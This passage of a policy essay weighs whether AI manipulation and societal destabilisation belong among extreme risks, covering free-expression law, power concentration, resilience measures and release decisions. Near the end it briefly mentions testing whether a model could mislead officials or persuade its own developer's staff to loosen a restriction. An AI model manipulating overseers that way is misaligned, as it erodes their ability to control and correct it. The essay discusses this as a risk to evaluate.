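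Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. For manipulation, the dilemma favours measures that are easy to reverse and useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

### Competition with weapons risks

If the list of extreme risks keeps growing, each one may get less attention. A company has limited safety staff, and its managers will delay only so many launches. If a vague manipulation threshold kept triggering false alarms, managers might also take the threshold for biological weapons less seriously. This concern is strongest for release decisions, where a rule has to be clear enough to stop a profitable product.

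The objection that work on persuasion takes resources from other extreme risks is weaker for research. A political scientist who studies persuasion wouldn't otherwise be testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus, though the two kinds of research may compete for the same grant. Seger's argument also suggests that work on persuasion helps protect against biological risks, because a country that can't get people to follow health advice is more exposed to a biological attack.

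Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that keeping separate lists is dangerous. When different teams study social harms and catastrophic ones, nobody may notice how the two combine. She proposes a central authority for the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. This could reveal connections that a narrow test would miss. But a company with ten safety researchers would still have to decide what they should work on first, and a framework that treats all risks as connected could make that choice harder.

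### Free expression and power over opinion

Campaigners, journalists and preachers also persuade people, so a government that treats persuasion as a danger may end up policing opinion. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and share information and ideas without interference by public authorities. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, for a recognised purpose such as public safety, and only as far as necessary in a democratic society.

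The protection also covers some false information. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a man had received a suspended prison sentence for distributing a forged newspaper during an election. The newspaper reported that President Leonid Kuchma, who was running again, had died. The European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated Article 10, and said that the article doesn't prohibit people from passing on information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. Although a chatbot has no human rights, the people who use it to speak and the people who want to read what it writes have them.

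Article 10 mainly limits states, so it offers less protection against a company. If a developer trains its model to refuse political persuasion, the refusal applies equally to a propaganda office and to a dissident writing a leaflet, who probably has fewer alternatives. If the developer allows some causes and refuses others, it is choosing which side gets skilled help.

Blocking a release can also concentrate power. If a model is too persuasive to release to the public, its developer and perhaps a government can still use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about this kind of exclusive access. A rule meant to protect public opinion could leave the strongest tools for influencing it with the people who already have the most power.

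The best reply is that most safeguards don't require judging anyone's opinions. Testing a model before release doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and platforms can remove fake accounts regardless of what they posted. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules on what a model may argue than against rules on testing and concealment. Limits on release fall in between, because they treat all viewpoints alike but take a useful tool away from everybody. A state would need good evidence of danger to show that such limits were necessary.

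### Resilience instead of release limits

One can take the danger seriously and still doubt that release thresholds are the main answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for this position on AI risks in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change, which they think will be slower. They favour many kinds of defence at once and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

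One of their reasons applies especially well to persuasion. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so restricting access to dangerous abilities can't be the only safeguard. Extra training can make even a small downloadable model persuasive, and a release threshold can't recall a model that people already have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of gradual loss of control, concluding that much of the response would have to come from how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces.

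The experts who worked on the bank-run scenario recommended action in seven areas:

- local and regional news;
- media literacy;
- ways to verify where content comes from;
- cybersecurity;
- the management of AI risks;
- crisis procedures for online platforms;
- government planning for crises in which people don't know what to believe.

Only one of the seven is specifically about AI, and most of the measures would help against rumours that people start themselves.

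The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that no single institution in Britain is responsible for keeping reliable information visible when it matters most. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute's security centre wants the government to prepare a strategy for countering AI-enabled disinformation that follows events such as terrorist attacks. A bank or ministry that publishes accurate information within an hour gives rumours less opportunity to spread, whether people or AI write them.

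Resilience also has limits. Better local news won't protect a minister whose only trusted adviser is an AI, or an AI developer whose staff trust their model too much. Those cases need controls inside governments and companies. Rebuilding local news could also take a decade, while a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a week. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, so their position allows some limits on release.

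### What the label changes

| | If manipulation is an extreme risk | If it is an ordinary form of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company tests the most persuasive version of a model before release | The company mainly watches for suspicious accounts after release |
| Release | The company must show that its safeguards are good enough, or wait | The release goes ahead, and the company bans people who break its rules |
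| Spending | More goes to human experiments, outside evaluators and security against theft | More goes to investigating misuse, and governments pay for most of the wider defences |

In the EU, companies that have signed the code of practice already have to test for manipulation, however they classify it in their own frameworks. The classification matters more outside the EU and in a company's internal rules, where it determines whether a safety team can delay a launch.

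Treating societal destabilisation as catastrophic would also change what companies have to test. A company concerned about misuse can count the propaganda accounts it closes, but one concerned about catastrophe needs to know whether its model can mislead an official who has advisers, whether its own staff would loosen a restriction at the model's request, and whether daily conversations over six months change people more than a single chat does. The study of daily conversations would be the slowest and could take longer than the gap between releases, but the company could run it on a model already in use and apply the results to the next one.

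Labelling societal destabilisation as catastrophic would matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. Companies applying their precautionary rule for biological weapons have added filters and released the model anyway, so the label wouldn't necessarily keep a persuasive model off the market. But filters can recognise requests for toxins far more easily than requests for manipulation. It would probably be more useful to restrict how people use the model, for example by checking the identity of customers who want to run thousands of personas.

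Whether societal destabilisation is labelled catastrophic may matter less for public spending than the debate suggests. A government can fund local reporters and rehearse its response to a bank run without first deciding whether AI manipulation belongs in the same risk category as nerve agents. It would benefit from both measures even if the next false rumour came from a teenager rather than an AI campaign.
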